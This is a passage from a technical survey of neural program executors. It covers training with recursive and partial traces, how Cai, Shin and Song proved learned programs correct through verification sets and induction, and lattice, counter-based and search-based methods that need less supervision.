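A model can get a perfect score on a finite test and still make rare errors. If errors were independent, a model with an error rate of about 1 in 75,000 steps would have a 5% chance of making no errors in a test of this size. At that rate, about a third of runs as long as the NPI's 60-number sort would contain an error. The researchers trained only one model with one random seed, and say their results don't establish correctness at arbitrary length.

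Failed versions of Xu, Yang and colleagues' model show why familiar steps matter more than short traces. One version had not been trained on steps that write very long lists of changes. When a step required it to combine 52 changes, it wrote "obj182" where it should have copied "obj47", then got the remaining 200 or so tokens right. The step was well formed and looked plausible, so a reader could easily have missed the error. Another version had not been trained on calls to functions without arguments, and made 7 mistakes in 3,544 steps of a program that used one. The researchers added both kinds of step to the training data for their final model, which then copied "obj47" correctly. They could do this because they had anticipated both gaps when designing the language. They have not measured how the model handles kinds of step that are still missing from its training data.

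## Proving a learned program correct

Testing can't rule out a rare error unless it covers every situation that can arise, and for most executors there are too many situations to test. In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song made the number manageable by changing the traces, with almost no change to the network's design. They trained NPIs to perform addition, bubble sort, topological sort and quicksort, and proved each learned program correct on inputs of any length. As far as they knew, nobody had done this for a neural program before.

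### Recursive traces

A recursive program solves a large problem by calling itself on a smaller one. It needs base cases, which it solves directly, and reduction rules, which bring every other problem closer to a base case. To add two long numbers, a recursive program adds the rightmost column, moves one column to the left and calls itself on the remaining columns. It stops when it reaches a column with no digits.

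These are the beginnings of an ordinary and a recursive trace for 47 + 38, with the actions inside CARRY and LSHIFT counted instead of listed:

```
Ordinary trace              Recursive trace

ADD                         ADD
  ADD1                        ADD1
    WRITE OUT 5                 WRITE OUT 5
    CARRY                       CARRY
      (3 actions)                 (3 actions)
  LSHIFT                      LSHIFT
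    (4 pointer moves)           (4 pointer moves)
  ADD1                        ADD
    WRITE OUT 8                 ADD1
  LSHIFT                          WRITE OUT 8
    ...                         LSHIFT
                                  ...
```

Both traces contain the same writes and pointer moves. After the first LSHIFT, the ordinary ADD processes the next column itself, while the recursive ADD calls a new ADD to process it.

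Every call starts with a hidden state of zeros. The ordinary ADD handles the whole sum in one call, so it carries one hidden state through every column. The recursive ADD calls ADD1, LSHIFT and then itself, and then finishes, however many columns are left. Since the new ADD starts from zeros, a column count like controller B's can't pass from one column to the next.

A 5,000-digit sum would nest 5,000 calls to ADD. But ADD calls itself as its last step, so the executor can use tail-call optimization, which discards the caller's record instead of keeping it on the stack.

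### The statement to be checked

Within one call, the network's next step output depends only on the step inputs it has received since the call began. Let i be such a sequence of step inputs, M(i) the network's next step output and P(i) the reference program's. Let V be the set of all sequences that can occur on valid problems. Cai, Shin and Song have to establish that

M(i) = P(i) for every i in V.

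If V is finite, the learned program can be verified by running the network and comparing the results. For ordinary addition V is infinite, because longer sums produce longer sequences. Even sums of exactly 20 columns involve about 10^40 combinations of digits. With recursive traces, no call to ADD is longer than three steps, so V is finite.

They build V from the reference program:

1. List every observation that can occur when the top-level program starts on a valid problem.
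2. Follow the reference program's next step from each one. If the step is a basic action, such as moving a pointer, work out which observations can come after it.
3. If the step calls another program, look up which observations can follow that program, given the observation at its start. This requires a table for each program, which starts out incomplete.
4. Add any new observations to the tables, and repeat until nothing changes.
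5. Run the reference program on the resulting observations and record the sequences of step inputs within each call.

The last task is to find complete problems whose runs together contain all of these sequences. These problems form the verification set. If the network's traces match the reference program's on every problem in this set, the statement holds.

V has to be exactly right. If it is too small, the network may later encounter an untested situation. If it is too large, it may contain sequences that no real problem produces, or for which the reference program defines no next step.

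### Two columns at a time

In the recursive run for 47 + 38, the first call to ADD receives these step inputs:

| Step | First number | Second number | Carry | Output | Correct step output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | blank | blank | Call ADD1 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | blank | 5 | Call LSHIFT |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | blank | Call ADD, then finish |

The third observation comes from the tens column, because LSHIFT has just moved the pointers there. The call depends only on two adjacent columns and on whether a carry came into the first of them. The ADD that starts at step 3 is in the same situation as any other ADD that starts on a 4, a 3 and a carry, with the same digits in the next column to the left.

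Cai, Shin and Song's verification set for addition contains 20,181 problems. They assume that the two numbers have equally many digits and no leading zeros, except for the number 0 itself. A count of the possible pairs of columns gives the same total:

- The first column can contain 10 × 10 pairs of digits, with or without an incoming carry, which makes 200 cases.
- If another column follows, it can contain any of 100 pairs of digits. That makes 200 × 100 = 20,000 cases.
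- If no column follows and a carry came in, the first column holds the leading digits of longer numbers. Neither can be 0, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 cases.
- If no column follows and no carry came in, single-digit sums cover all 100 cases.

The researchers can produce an incoming carry by putting a column such as 1 + 9 to the right. The same runs also test ADD1, CARRY and LSHIFT.

Induction extends the result to sums of any length. Suppose the network correctly adds any n remaining columns. Given n + 1 columns, ADD1 writes the right digit and carry, LSHIFT moves to the next column, and the recursive call to ADD has n columns left, which it adds correctly by assumption. The program stops when no digits or carry remain, and each recursive call has one fewer column to add, so the run always ends.

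The 200 training sums had at most three digits, so they contained at most 600 columns and covered at most 3% of the 20,181 combinations tested. The network had to generalize to get the rest right.

### The four programs

The verified networks learned from very few traces:

| Program | Training traces | Verification set |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200, with up to 3 digits | 20,181 sums |
| Bubble sort (variant) | 3, from arrays of 6 or 7 numbers | One array of 10 numbers |
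| Topological sort | 6, from graphs of 5 or 7 points | 73 graphs |
| Quicksort | 4, from arrays of 5 numbers | One array of 10 numbers |

All four networks produced the reference program's trace on every problem in their verification set. A single array can be enough for this check because sorting it involves many calls, each of which tests a sequence in V. For quicksort, that array was [8, 2, 1, 2, 0, 8, 5, 8, 3, 7].

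The main bubble sort experiment used a different network, trained on 100 traces from arrays of at most two numbers. Bubble sort repeats three things: whole sweeps, the comparisons within a sweep, and the pointer moves back to the start. Cai, Shin and Song tried traces with no recursion, with a self-call only for the sweeps, and with self-calls for all three. They tested each version on 30 random arrays of each length:

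| Numbers in the array | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recursion | 100% | 6.7% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sweeps only | 100% | 23% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full recursion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Partial recursion hardly helped because a single sweep still took more steps on a longer array. To keep every call short, the traces have to use recursion in place of every loop whose length depends on the input.

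Quicksort moves the numbers no larger than the last one to the left of it, then sorts the two parts in the same way. Its recursive version calls itself twice, and the first self-call comes in the middle of a longer list of steps, so the caller has to resume with its hidden state intact. A call still takes at most 11 steps. The recursive version sorted all the test arrays, while the ordinary version got steadily worse:

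| Numbers in the array | 7 | 11 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quicksort | 100% | 73.3% | 60% | 30% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Recursive quicksort | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For addition and topological sort, recursion made a visible difference only when training data were very scarce. When trained on the full sets, the ordinary programs also solved every test problem, including sums of up to 5,000 digits and graphs of up to 120 points. When trained on a single graph, the ordinary topological sort nearly always failed, while the recursive version never did. Cai, Shin and Song also trained both addition programs on five single-digit sums. If these included 8 + 2 and 2 + 3, the recursive program could add 822 and 233, because each column is one of those two sums. The ordinary program failed on such problems.

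### How the encoder affects the proof

Cai, Shin and Song could not easily verify the bubble sort network in the first accuracy table because its encoder, like Reed and de Freitas's, supplied the two numbers under the pointers, which made V much larger. The pointers move one place in each step of a sweep, so a step involves three neighboring numbers. With single digits, there are 1,000 combinations.

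They therefore changed the encoder for the verified version. Instead of the numbers themselves, it now supplies only whether the first is less than or equal to the second, whether each pointer is inside the array, and whether the last sweep is over. The step now involves two yes-or-no comparisons, which have four possible combinations except at the ends of the array. The change also lets the network sort anything that can be compared, not only digits.

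Even with the new encoder, the ordinary program generalized poorly to longer arrays. After training on arrays of six and seven numbers, it sorted 86.7% of arrays of seven numbers, 6.7% of arrays of eight and none of nine or more. The recursive program sorted every test array, up to 70 numbers long.

The proof became easier partly because the network had less to do. Ordinary code now compares the numbers, and the proof assumes that this code is correct. For the addition task, the network still has to learn that 7 + 8 gives a 5 and a carry, so addition needs a much larger verification set.

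The other two encoders also hide the data. The one for topological sort supplies the color of the current starting point, the color of the next point to visit, and whether the stack is empty. There are four colors, one of which marks an invalid point, so there are at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, most of which can't occur. The encoder leaves out the points' numbers because a large graph would contain numbers that never appeared in training. The quicksort encoder supplies four yes-or-no values.

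The choice of basic actions also affects how hard a program is to verify. An earlier version of quicksort had no action for moving one pointer directly to another's position, so it needed more programs and more observations. It worked equally well on new arrays, but Cai, Shin and Song replaced it because it was too complicated for them to work out the base cases and reduction rules. They note that small differences in the traces and observations can make verification much harder or easier. Someone who wants a proof should therefore plan for it before recording traces, because a design that is accurate on test inputs may still be too complicated to verify.

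### Where the proofs could fail

The tests are reliable only if V is complete. Cai, Shin and Song worked out V by reasoning about each task, and thought that software might be able to do this in future. For the sorting tasks, they then generated random problems until these covered V. If they had left a possible sequence out of V, the network could have passed every test and still failed on a real input.

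The published proof for addition also covers only the problems that Cai, Shin and Song defined as valid, in which the two numbers have the same length and neither has a leading zero. This excludes 96 + 125, even if the first number is padded to 096. The researchers say that both restrictions are easy to remove, and by the count above, allowing leading zeros would add only 19 problems to the set. But the proof won't cover such sums until somebody runs those tests.

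The proof holds only if the basic actions and the observations are correct. If "move left" sometimes failed to move a pointer, the observations would no longer follow the tables used to build V. In bubble sort, ordinary code also counts the sweeps and sets the signal that sorting is finished, so an error in that code would make sorting fail even with a perfectly trained network.

The topological sort task shows why the reference program has to be correct too. If followed literally, the paper's short pseudocode stops as soon as its stack is empty, before it has listed a starting point that has arrows leading out of it. On the five-point graph with arrows 1→2, 1→5, 2→4, 2→5 and 3→5, it would return 4, 5, 2, 3 and omit 1. The longer code that generates the traces uses a different stopping test and returns 4, 5, 2, 1, 3. If the researchers had generated traces from the short version, a network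 could have matched every step and passed verification while still omitting points from the list.

Even the complete list is a valid topological order only when read from right to left, because the program writes down each point after the points its arrows lead to. The reversed order is harmless if the user knows about it, but no one would discover it by comparing traces.

The proof also assumes that the network behaves in use as it did in the tests. It must have the same weights, and ordinary code must reset the hidden state at every call. Floating-point results can differ between computers, as Szász and colleagues showed, so moving the network to different hardware could change its output at a step where its two best options were nearly tied. Rerunning the verification set on the new hardware would show whether any of the tested outputs had changed.

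Finally, V has to be small enough to test. Cai, Shin and Song acknowledge that their procedure is inadequate for tasks with images of handwritten digits or samples of speech, where the possible inputs may be infinite. If a network read the digits of a sum from photographs, the proof could still cover the steps after each digit is recognized, but not the recognition itself.

### Keeping a proof when the network learns more

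A proof applies to one set of weights, so further training can invalidate it. In *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction*, Xiao, Liao and Yuan (2018) trained a recursive NPI on one set of programs until it was 100% accurate, then taught it a second set. They froze the core but still adjusted the keys for looking up programs. Accuracy on the first set fell to between 1.7% and 12.9%.

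Their alternative limits what the core has to learn to four templates, which they call combinators. One runs programs in sequence, one chooses between alternatives, and two handle recursion. The simpler recursive template works like this:

- If the condition holds, run program A, then program B, then this template again.
- Otherwise, run program C.

One sweep of bubble sort fits this template. The condition is that the second pointer has not reached the end. A compares and swaps two numbers, and B moves the pointers. A separate small network, called a detector, tests the condition and passes only a 0 or a 1 to the core. The core never receives the data, so an inspector can verify the core without knowing which task it will perform.

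Eleven short traces are enough to train the core on all four templates. Xiao and colleagues then verify the core and freeze it permanently. A new task requires only new detectors and a list of which programs fill the blanks. They prove, again by induction, that a program is correct if its template, its detector and the programs in its blanks all work correctly. In their experiment, the core learned a second set of templates with 97.7% accuracy and remained 100% accurate on the first.

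The separation also reduces testing. By their count, verifying bubble sort takes 123 test inputs for the four detectors, compared with 2,078 for a recursive NPI. The 2,078 figure presumably refers to the original encoder, which supplies the numbers themselves, since Cai, Shin and Song needed only one array with the new encoder.

Xiao and colleagues also state that any recursive program can be rewritten with their templates, but they support this with a conversion procedure rather than a formal proof. Someone still has to rewrite each program correctly, because their theorem guarantees only that the network will execute the program it is given.

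### Recursion without verification

A recursive program is easier to verify but can still be wrong. Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning*, trained an NPI by reinforcement learning, without recorded traces. They trained it to do recursive bubble sort on lists of two to four numbers. On its own, the network sorted 70% of lists of 10 numbers and 10% of lists of 100, but it sorted all of them when it could use a search procedure to try out possible actions in advance.

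The same researchers could prove some of their networks correct on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one pillar to another, one disk at a time, using a third pillar as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Pierrot and colleagues trained their network on two disks. For some trained networks, the solution consisted of these eight steps:

1. Swap the roles of the spare and target pillars.
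2. Call the same program to move all but the largest disk.
3. Swap the two roles back.
4. Move the largest disk to the target.
5. Swap the roles of the source and spare pillars.
6. Call the same program to move the other disks onto the largest.
7. Swap the two roles back.
8. Stop.

In the Tower of Hanoi task, the network receives five yes-or-no observations, including which moves are legal and whether only one disk is left. If the recursive calls work correctly, these observations are the same at each step for any number of disks from two up. Because the network is deterministic, it then takes the same eight steps each time, and the proof follows by induction on the number of disks. An inspector therefore only has to check that the network solves the puzzle with one disk and with two.

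The observations at steps 1 and 2 are identical but the correct actions differ, so the network needs its hidden state to choose correctly. A proof is still possible if the hidden state lasts only eight steps. Pierrot and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't apply to every network they trained, since some solve the two-disk puzzle in another way.

### Proofs for a controller that never resets

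Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, object that recursive traces reveal too much about the reference program, because they label every call and return. Their own traces record only what the program reads, writes and does next as it moves around a grid one cell at a time. The controller has to learn what to remember, and its hidden state lasts for the whole run, so they can't limit the length of a call, as Cai, Shin and Song did to make V finite.

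Testing on longer inputs doesn't prove a learned program correct. Papazov and colleagues constructed a controller that matches the reference program on every binary sum with numbers of up to three digits, yet stops too early on longer ones. It uses 14 internal states, compared with 11 for the reference program. They also proved that no algorithm can take any two controllers of this kind and return a length L such that agreement on all inputs up to L guarantees agreement on every input. A controller could differ from the reference only on inputs longer than the running time of some other program, so a reliable L would make it possible to determine whether that other program ever stops, which no algorithm can do in general.

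This doesn't contradict the 2017 proofs, which rely on the structure of particular programs and not on a universal test length. Papazov and colleagues also use the structure of the controller, but first they have to extract it from the network:

1. They run the trained controller on random inputs and record its hidden states.
2. They group together hidden states that lie within a small distance of each other, and treat each group as a state of a finite automaton.
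3. They merge these states until each combination of state and symbol leads to only one next state.
4. If the merging produces a contradiction, they halve the distance and start again.

They then match the automaton's states to the phases of the reference program. Binary multiplication has 67 phases, such as scanning the left number or adding a column with a carry. They prove that the phases cover every valid run, and that every allowed transition performs the right action and leads to another matching pair of state and phase. By induction, the automaton and the reference program agree throughout every valid run.

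Papazov and colleagues produced eight such proofs, using GPT-6 Astra to write them and verifying the arguments themselves. Software checks the individual transitions. The proofs cover binary and decimal addition and multiplication, including on numbers with different lengths and leading zeros. They also cover an interpreter that reads a Turing machine's description from the grid and simulates it. Its controller learned from as few as 75 traces of five machines, and the extracted automaton correctly simulates every binary Turing machine on every nonempty binary input.

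These proofs are about the automaton. To extend them to the network, Papazov and colleagues have to assume that further runs would never add anything to the extracted automaton. In one example, the automaton stopped changing after 23 sampled runs, which is encouraging but doesn't prove the assumption.

Some of their networks have a hidden state made of probabilities, one for each internal state. Ideally one of these is 1 and the others are 0. Let ε be the largest total deviation from this ideal in any run, ρ the largest rounding error in an action's score, and μ the smallest lead that the correct action would have over its nearest rival in the ideal case. The network always chooses correctly if

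μ > ε + 2ρ.

With a lead of 0.9, a deviation of 0.1 and a rounding error of 0.001, the correct action would still be ahead by at least 0.798. But the bound on ε has to hold for every valid input and every length of run, and the researchers support this only with measurements.

Anyone who needs certainty could replace the network with the automaton, which is a small table of rules. Cai, Shin and Song's proofs apply to the network itself, because their tests cover everything that can influence a step within one call. This coverage requires a trace with labeled calls and a hidden state that ordinary code regularly resets.

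### Other kinds of guarantee

Restricting the hidden state to a few named values also makes exhaustive testing possible. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova concluded from such tests that their trained graph networks follow the reference algorithm on graphs of any size. They can't guarantee that training will produce a correct network, so each newly trained one needs its own tests.

For larger recurrent controllers, exact methods can take too much computation. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* instead samples hidden states that the controller can reach in its own runs and estimates, with high confidence, how often unwanted behavior occurs among them. The estimate depends on how well the samples cover the possible histories, and on a second trained network that predicts which hidden states are reachable. A low failure rate is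 much less useful than a proof when an executor has to take thousands of correct steps in a row.

Recent theoretical work tries to guarantee the outcome of training in advance. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that enough networks, with their outputs averaged and rounded to 0 or 1, will with high probability execute binary instructions exactly. The proof starts from an idealized, infinitely wide network. Papazov and colleagues point out that these networks need retraining whenever the memory grows, and that training for arithmetic remains untested because it would require so many networks.

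*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends this approach to graph algorithms. Its training data consist of hand-designed binary instructions, which take so long to check by reasoning that the paper also tests them by experiment. The guarantee is therefore no better than the instructions, just as Cai, Shin and Song's proofs are no better than their reference programs. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) identifies conditions under which a graph network trained on finitely many examples is guaranteed to work on graphs of every size. One condition is that training successfully minimizes a particular loss that penalizes solutions unlikely to extend to larger graphs. For shortest paths, a suitable penalty greatly reduces the number of training examples the guarantee requires.

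## What traces cost and how far they can be thinned out

For a guarantee that rests on a reference program, someone has to write that program and record its steps as traces. Training can require very few traces. Cai, Shin and Song trained each of their verified networks on at most 200, and Reed and de Freitas's NPI learned to sort from 8, while a network trained without traces needed more than 250 examples. But each trace contains many labels, and someone has to do a lot of design work before recording the first trace.

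### What goes into a full trace

To train an NPI, somebody has to supply:

- a source of correct steps, which is either a reference program or a person who demonstrates the task
- a fixed list of subprograms, and a decision about which of them calls which
- a label for every call, argument and return.

The labels have to cover every level of the program, because Reed and de Freitas train each program on examples of the calls it makes to its immediate subprograms. To add 96 and 125, the network takes 21 actions on the scratch pad. A full trace also labels the eight calls to ADD1, CARRY and LSHIFT, and the nine points where those calls and ADD itself finish.

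If a reference program exists, a few extra lines of code can print all these labels, and producing a thousand traces takes little more work than producing ten. The design work is the same however many traces there are. For example, Cai, Shin and Song had to redesign their quicksort because they couldn't verify the first version.

When a person demonstrates the task, labeling the trace takes a lot of work. A depth camera can record how the person's limbs move, and software can log mouse clicks, but neither records which subtask the person was working on, so somebody has to add that afterwards.

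Researchers have therefore tried to train executors on less. For 96 + 125, the options look like this:

| Supervision | Calls and returns | Actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | All 17 | All 21 | 221 |
| Flat action sequence | None | All 21 | 221 |
| Partial trace | Some or none | Some | 221 |
| Correctness tests | None | None | Whether each program did its job |
| Input–output pair | None | None | 221 |

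### Inferring the calls from the actions

In *Neural Program Lattices*, Li, Tarlow and colleagues (2017) trained an NPI mostly on flat action sequences, which record the actions and the state of the scratch pad but not the subprogram calls. They added a few full traces to show the network the intended subprograms.

The difficulty is that many different sets of calls could have produced the same actions. There are 2^20, or about a million, ways to divide 21 actions into consecutive groups, even before anyone names the groups or nests one inside another. Ideally, training would raise the total probability of all the full traces that fit a recorded action sequence:

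log P(actions) = log Σ P(full trace), summed over every full trace that contains exactly those actions.

Adding up the possibilities one by one would take far too long, so Li and colleagues group them. Let y(t, d, i) be the probability that after t steps the executor is d calls deep and has produced exactly the first i recorded actions. It can reach that position by returning from a deeper call, taking the next recorded action, or making a call:

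y(t+1, d, i) = y(t, d+1, i) · P(return) + y(t, d, i−1) · P(action i) + y(t, d−1, i) · P(call).

Suppose the network is working out the probability of being one call deep with two actions done:

| Previous position | Its probability | Next step | Probability of that step | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two calls deep, two actions done | 0.1 | Return | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| One call deep, one action done | 0.4 | Take the second recorded action | 0.7 | 0.28 |
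| No calls deep, two actions done | 0.2 | Call a subprogram | 0.3 | 0.06 |

The total is 0.39. Together, these positions form the lattice. For 96 + 125, which takes 38 steps and has up to two nested calls below ADD, the lattice has about 2,500 positions. Training raises the probability of finishing ADD with all 21 actions done.

The saving makes the gradient approximate. Different histories that reach the same position have different hidden states and call stacks, and the lattice stores only a weighted average of them, much like a soft read. The scratch pad doesn't need averaging, because its state depends only on the actions taken so far. When the trained network runs, it always takes the most probable option, so an inspector can still log definite calls.

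Li and colleagues trained the network on sums of 1 to 10 digits, with 16 traces for each length. One of the 16 was a full trace and the rest were flat sequences, so only 10 of the 160 traces were full. The network performed about as well as an NPI trained on 160 full traces. An NPI trained on only 10 full traces couldn't add numbers longer than those in its training data, so the flat sequences clearly helped.

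These results describe the better networks, not typical ones. Li and colleagues found that both designs were sensitive to the random seed. For each design, they trained 100 networks, repeatedly drew 25 at random, and picked the one in each draw that was most accurate on a separate set of 10-digit sums. They then reported the average score of the networks they had picked. A single trained network might score much worse.

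The lattice method also can't start from flat sequences alone. It still needs a few hand-crafted abstractions, according to a Cambridge dissertation by Rampersad (2017). This is because, according to a poster on the same work, the network gets no gradient until it has some probability of producing the entire action sequence correctly. Rampersad proposed an extra training term that scores each action separately, given that the earlier ones were right.

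An inspector can still check every action against a recorded one, but most of the traces don't record the calls. Suppose the network treats the carry pointer's move back to the right as the first action of LSHIFT instead of the last action of CARRY. The actions are the same and the sum is right, so an inspector who compares only actions would pass the run. But LSHIFT now has to work out from the digits whether there has just been a carry, which it never has to do in the reference program. The calls matter because they determine when the hidden state resets, and Cai, Shin and Song's proofs depend on those resets.

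### Replacing the hidden state with a counter

*Parametrized Hierarchical Procedures for Neural Programming* (Fox, Shin and colleagues, 2018) also used a mixture of full traces and flat sequences for training, but removed the recurrent hidden state. Each procedure instead has a program counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 with each step the procedure takes. Two small networks control the procedure. One selects the next action or call, and the other determines whether to return. Both receive only the current observation and the counter.

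When the executor adds 45 and 37, for example, it begins as follows:

1. ADD calls ADD1, which calls WRITE. All three counters are at 0.
2. WRITE puts a 2 in the output row and returns.
3. ADD1 doesn't return, because 5 + 7 produces a carry. Its counter goes up to 1, and it calls CARRY.
4. CARRY moves the carry pointer to the left.

At this point the executor's entire memory is "ADD at 0, ADD1 at 1, CARRY at 0". An inspector can log all of it, so no information passes from one step to the next without being recorded.

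The small memory also makes training more exact. Let ξ be the recorded observations and actions, and ζ the unrecorded procedures and counters. Then

gradient of log P(ξ) = Σ P(ζ | ξ) × gradient of log P(ζ, ξ), summed over every possible ζ.

Each explanation of the trace influences training in proportion to its probability. If an action came from WRITE with probability 0.8 and from CARRY with probability 0.2, WRITE gets four times as much weight. With three low-level procedures, there are only 63 combinations of procedure and counter at the 21st action, so there is no need to average stacks. Fox and colleagues train the lowest level first, then replace the actions in the flat sequences with the calls that the trained procedures probably made, and train the level above on the result.

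Using 160 addition traces, of which only 3 were full, they trained an executor that made no errors in tests at 500 or 1,000 digits. According to figures from Li and colleagues, the lattice with 10 full traces was perfect at 500 digits but not at 1,000, and an NPI with 160 full traces was imperfect at both. (Reed and de Freitas's own NPI, which trained on longer sums, reached 3,000 digits.)

The figure of 3 full traces needs qualification. Fox and colleagues made sure that the 160 traces together included every possible column of digits. With fewer than 10 full traces, they also had to stop training the top-level procedure early, and they tested several saved versions to find one that worked, so testing made up for some of the missing labels.

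The second task, NanoCraft, involves walking around a 6 × 6 grid and placing blocks to form a rectangular building. Some of the blocks are already in place. These are the shares of test runs that were entirely correct after training on 64 demonstrations:

| Full traces among the 64 | Neural Program Lattice | Parametrized Hierarchical Procedures |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50.2% | 96.9% |
| 64 | 72.4% | 100% |

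With 64 full traces there are no calls to infer, so the difference in the second row can't come from better inference. Fox and colleagues attribute it at least partly to their simpler model. The task may also have contributed, because Li and colleagues' version included the blocks' colors and materials.

A counter can cause the same kind of mistake as a hidden state. Fox and colleagues warn that the network that decides when to return may learn to depend on the counter for no good reason, and then fail on values it never met in training. ADD's counter goes up by 1 for every column, so such a network could behave exactly like controller B, which stopped after 25 columns. To address this, they tried versions in which that network didn't receive the counter. The fault would be easy to find, because the addition task has only 14,641 possible observations, and an inspector could test the lower-level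 procedures on all of them at every counter value those procedures reach. Fox and colleagues report test results but no proof.

The design is also limited to procedures that take no arguments, and its training method doesn't support recursion, so it can't use recursive traces. When flat sequences greatly outnumbered full traces, the model could infer a different hierarchy of procedures from the intended one, and Fox and colleagues had to give the full traces more weight. They leave open whether such alternatives are as accurate and readable as the original. A later paper, *Hierarchical Variational Imitation Learning of Control Programs*, infers the hierarchy from traces of observations and actions. If no trace labels any calls, an inspector has to work out what each procedure does before checking whether it does it correctly.

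### Hints about some of the steps

Flat sequences still record every action. Mirman and colleagues supplied only parts of the trace to train machines that can also learn from inputs and outputs alone.

One of these is the Neural Turing Machine, and the other is the neural random-access machine, which is closer to an ordinary processor. It has fixed modules, such as READ, WRITE, ADD, SUB and a less-than test. At every step, the controller connects them into a circuit by choosing which registers or earlier modules supply each module's inputs. These choices are soft, and each register holds a probability for each whole number it could contain instead of a single number.

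Suppose one register holds 2 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2, and another holds 1 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. Adding them gives 3 with probability 0.72, 4 with probability 0.26 and 5 with probability 0.02. Like soft reads, computing with probabilities in this way lets gradient descent adjust the controller's choices.

A partial trace gives the correct value of some internal quantity, such as the position of the read head, at some steps of some examples. The training loss then includes the difference between that value and the machine's own, and the trace does not constrain anything else the machine does.

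Mirman and colleagues trained Neural Turing Machines to flip the third bit of a sequence, turning 0100 into 0110, for example. Without hints, some machines fitted the training examples but didn't generalize, and their read and write heads moved chaotically. Others generalized but still behaved oddly. One gave the third bit less weight than the others when reading it, and its heads moved erratically near the end of the sequence. Mirman and colleagues also trained machines with hints, giving them the correct read head positions for 10% of the examples. Every machine they trained this way learned a readable method, which was to write the sequence to memory and read it back in order.

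This task is very small, and hints with little detail are enough to determine how to do it. In a broader set of experiments, Mirman and colleagues found that partial traces helped both kinds of machine even when some of the hints were wrong. But whoever writes the hints needs some idea of how a solution would use the machine's parts. Mirman and colleagues compare this with an approach in which a person writes a sketch of the program and the machine fills in the gaps. Unlike a hint, which applies to one step of one run, a sketch applies to every run.

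In the bit-flipping task, the hints record only where the machine should read. An inspector can compare the machine's reads with them, and can also check new runs against the rule behind them, which is to read the cells in order. The machine learns where to write, how much to erase and what to keep in its hidden state without hints, so an inspector has no recorded standard for checking these.

Methods at the bottom of this scale use no hints. In *Neural Functional Programming* (2016), Feser, Brockschmidt and colleagues learn programs from input–output examples and study how the programming language's design affects the success rate. They vary features such as data types and built-in control flow, so that the language supplies some of the structure that labels would otherwise provide.

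### Why the NPI needs more labels

Mirman and colleagues argue that an NPI can't learn from arbitrarily sparse hints, because its steps are not differentiable. In the earlier example, the core produced the key (0.9, 0.2), which matched ADD1 better than LSHIFT. If a small change to the weights turned the key into (0.89, 0.21), the NPI would still call ADD1, and the rest of the run would be the same. The final answer therefore gives gradient descent no information about how to improve the key. A larger change might switch the call to LSHIFT, but the answer would then change abruptly.

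Full traces label every choice. A choice without a label would get no training signal, so a trace must at least include the correct value of each discontinuous quantity. For an NPI, these quantities include every program call. A Neural Turing Machine has no such minimum because all its operations are continuous.

Mirman and colleagues also apply the argument to Neural Program Lattices, where it is only partly convincing. The lattice blends the possible calls during training, which makes the unlabeled ones differentiable, but it still needs every action and the state of the environment at each step. The argument also assumes that the training signal has to pass through the run as a gradient, which isn't necessary for a method that tries whole sequences of steps and keeps the successful ones.

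### Tests and search instead of traces

AlphaNPI, which Pierrot and colleagues used for bubble sort and the Tower of Hanoi, uses no recorded traces. For every program, the user supplies a condition that must hold before it starts and a test of whether it has succeeded. For bubble sort, both pointers must start at the left end of the list, and the list must be sorted when the program finishes. The user also gives each program a level, and a program can call only lower-level programs or, if the user allows recursion, itself.

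The system creates its own traces by tree search, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero:

1. The network gives each possible next step a probability, and estimates how likely the program is to succeed from the current state.
2. The search simulates many continuations. It favors steps that have led to good results, steps the network considers likely, and steps it has rarely tried.
3. If a step calls a program learned earlier, the search starts a new tree to carry out that program.
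4. After a set number of simulations, the system takes one of the steps, usually one that the search visited often, and repeats the process from the new state.
5. When the program stops, the test gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

The network then trains to match the search's choices and predict the reward:

loss = −Σ π_search(a) · log π(a) + (V − r)²,

where π_search(a) is the share of attention the search gave to step a, π(a) is the network's own probability for that step, V is its prediction and r is the reward. The first term has the same form as trace supervision, except that the labels come from the search. If a subprogram fails its own test, the system discards the whole trace, because the calling program may have done nothing wrong.

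Pierrot and colleagues trained AlphaNPI on ordinary, non-recursive bubble sort with lists of 2 to 7 numbers. They then tested it on 40 lists of each length:

| Numbers in the list | 10 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with search | 100% | 100% | 95% | 40% |
| Network alone | 85% | 85% | 40% | 10% |

The network is much less reliable without the search, so the search has to keep running when the system is used. This approach needs fewer labels but more computation, although training took only about two hours on a laptop.

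AlphaNPI also depends heavily on the list of subprograms. Pierrot and colleagues calculate that bubble sort takes about 5n² basic actions for a list of n numbers, or 245 for 7 numbers. With subprograms for a sweep and for moving the pointers back, the top-level program needs only 2n calls, or 14. A random search might find a correct sequence of 14 steps but is very unlikely to find one of 245. When Pierrot and colleagues removed the subprograms and trained on lists of up to 4 numbers, the system with search sorted 42% of lists of 4 and 1% of lists of 6. The user no longer has to specify how each program works but still has to divide the task into suitable parts.

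Other design choices also guide the method. The observation includes a bit, computed by ordinary code, that indicates whether the list is sorted. To get recursive solutions, Pierrot and colleagues subtracted 0.9 from the reward for non-recursive ones, but some networks still found non-recursive solutions.

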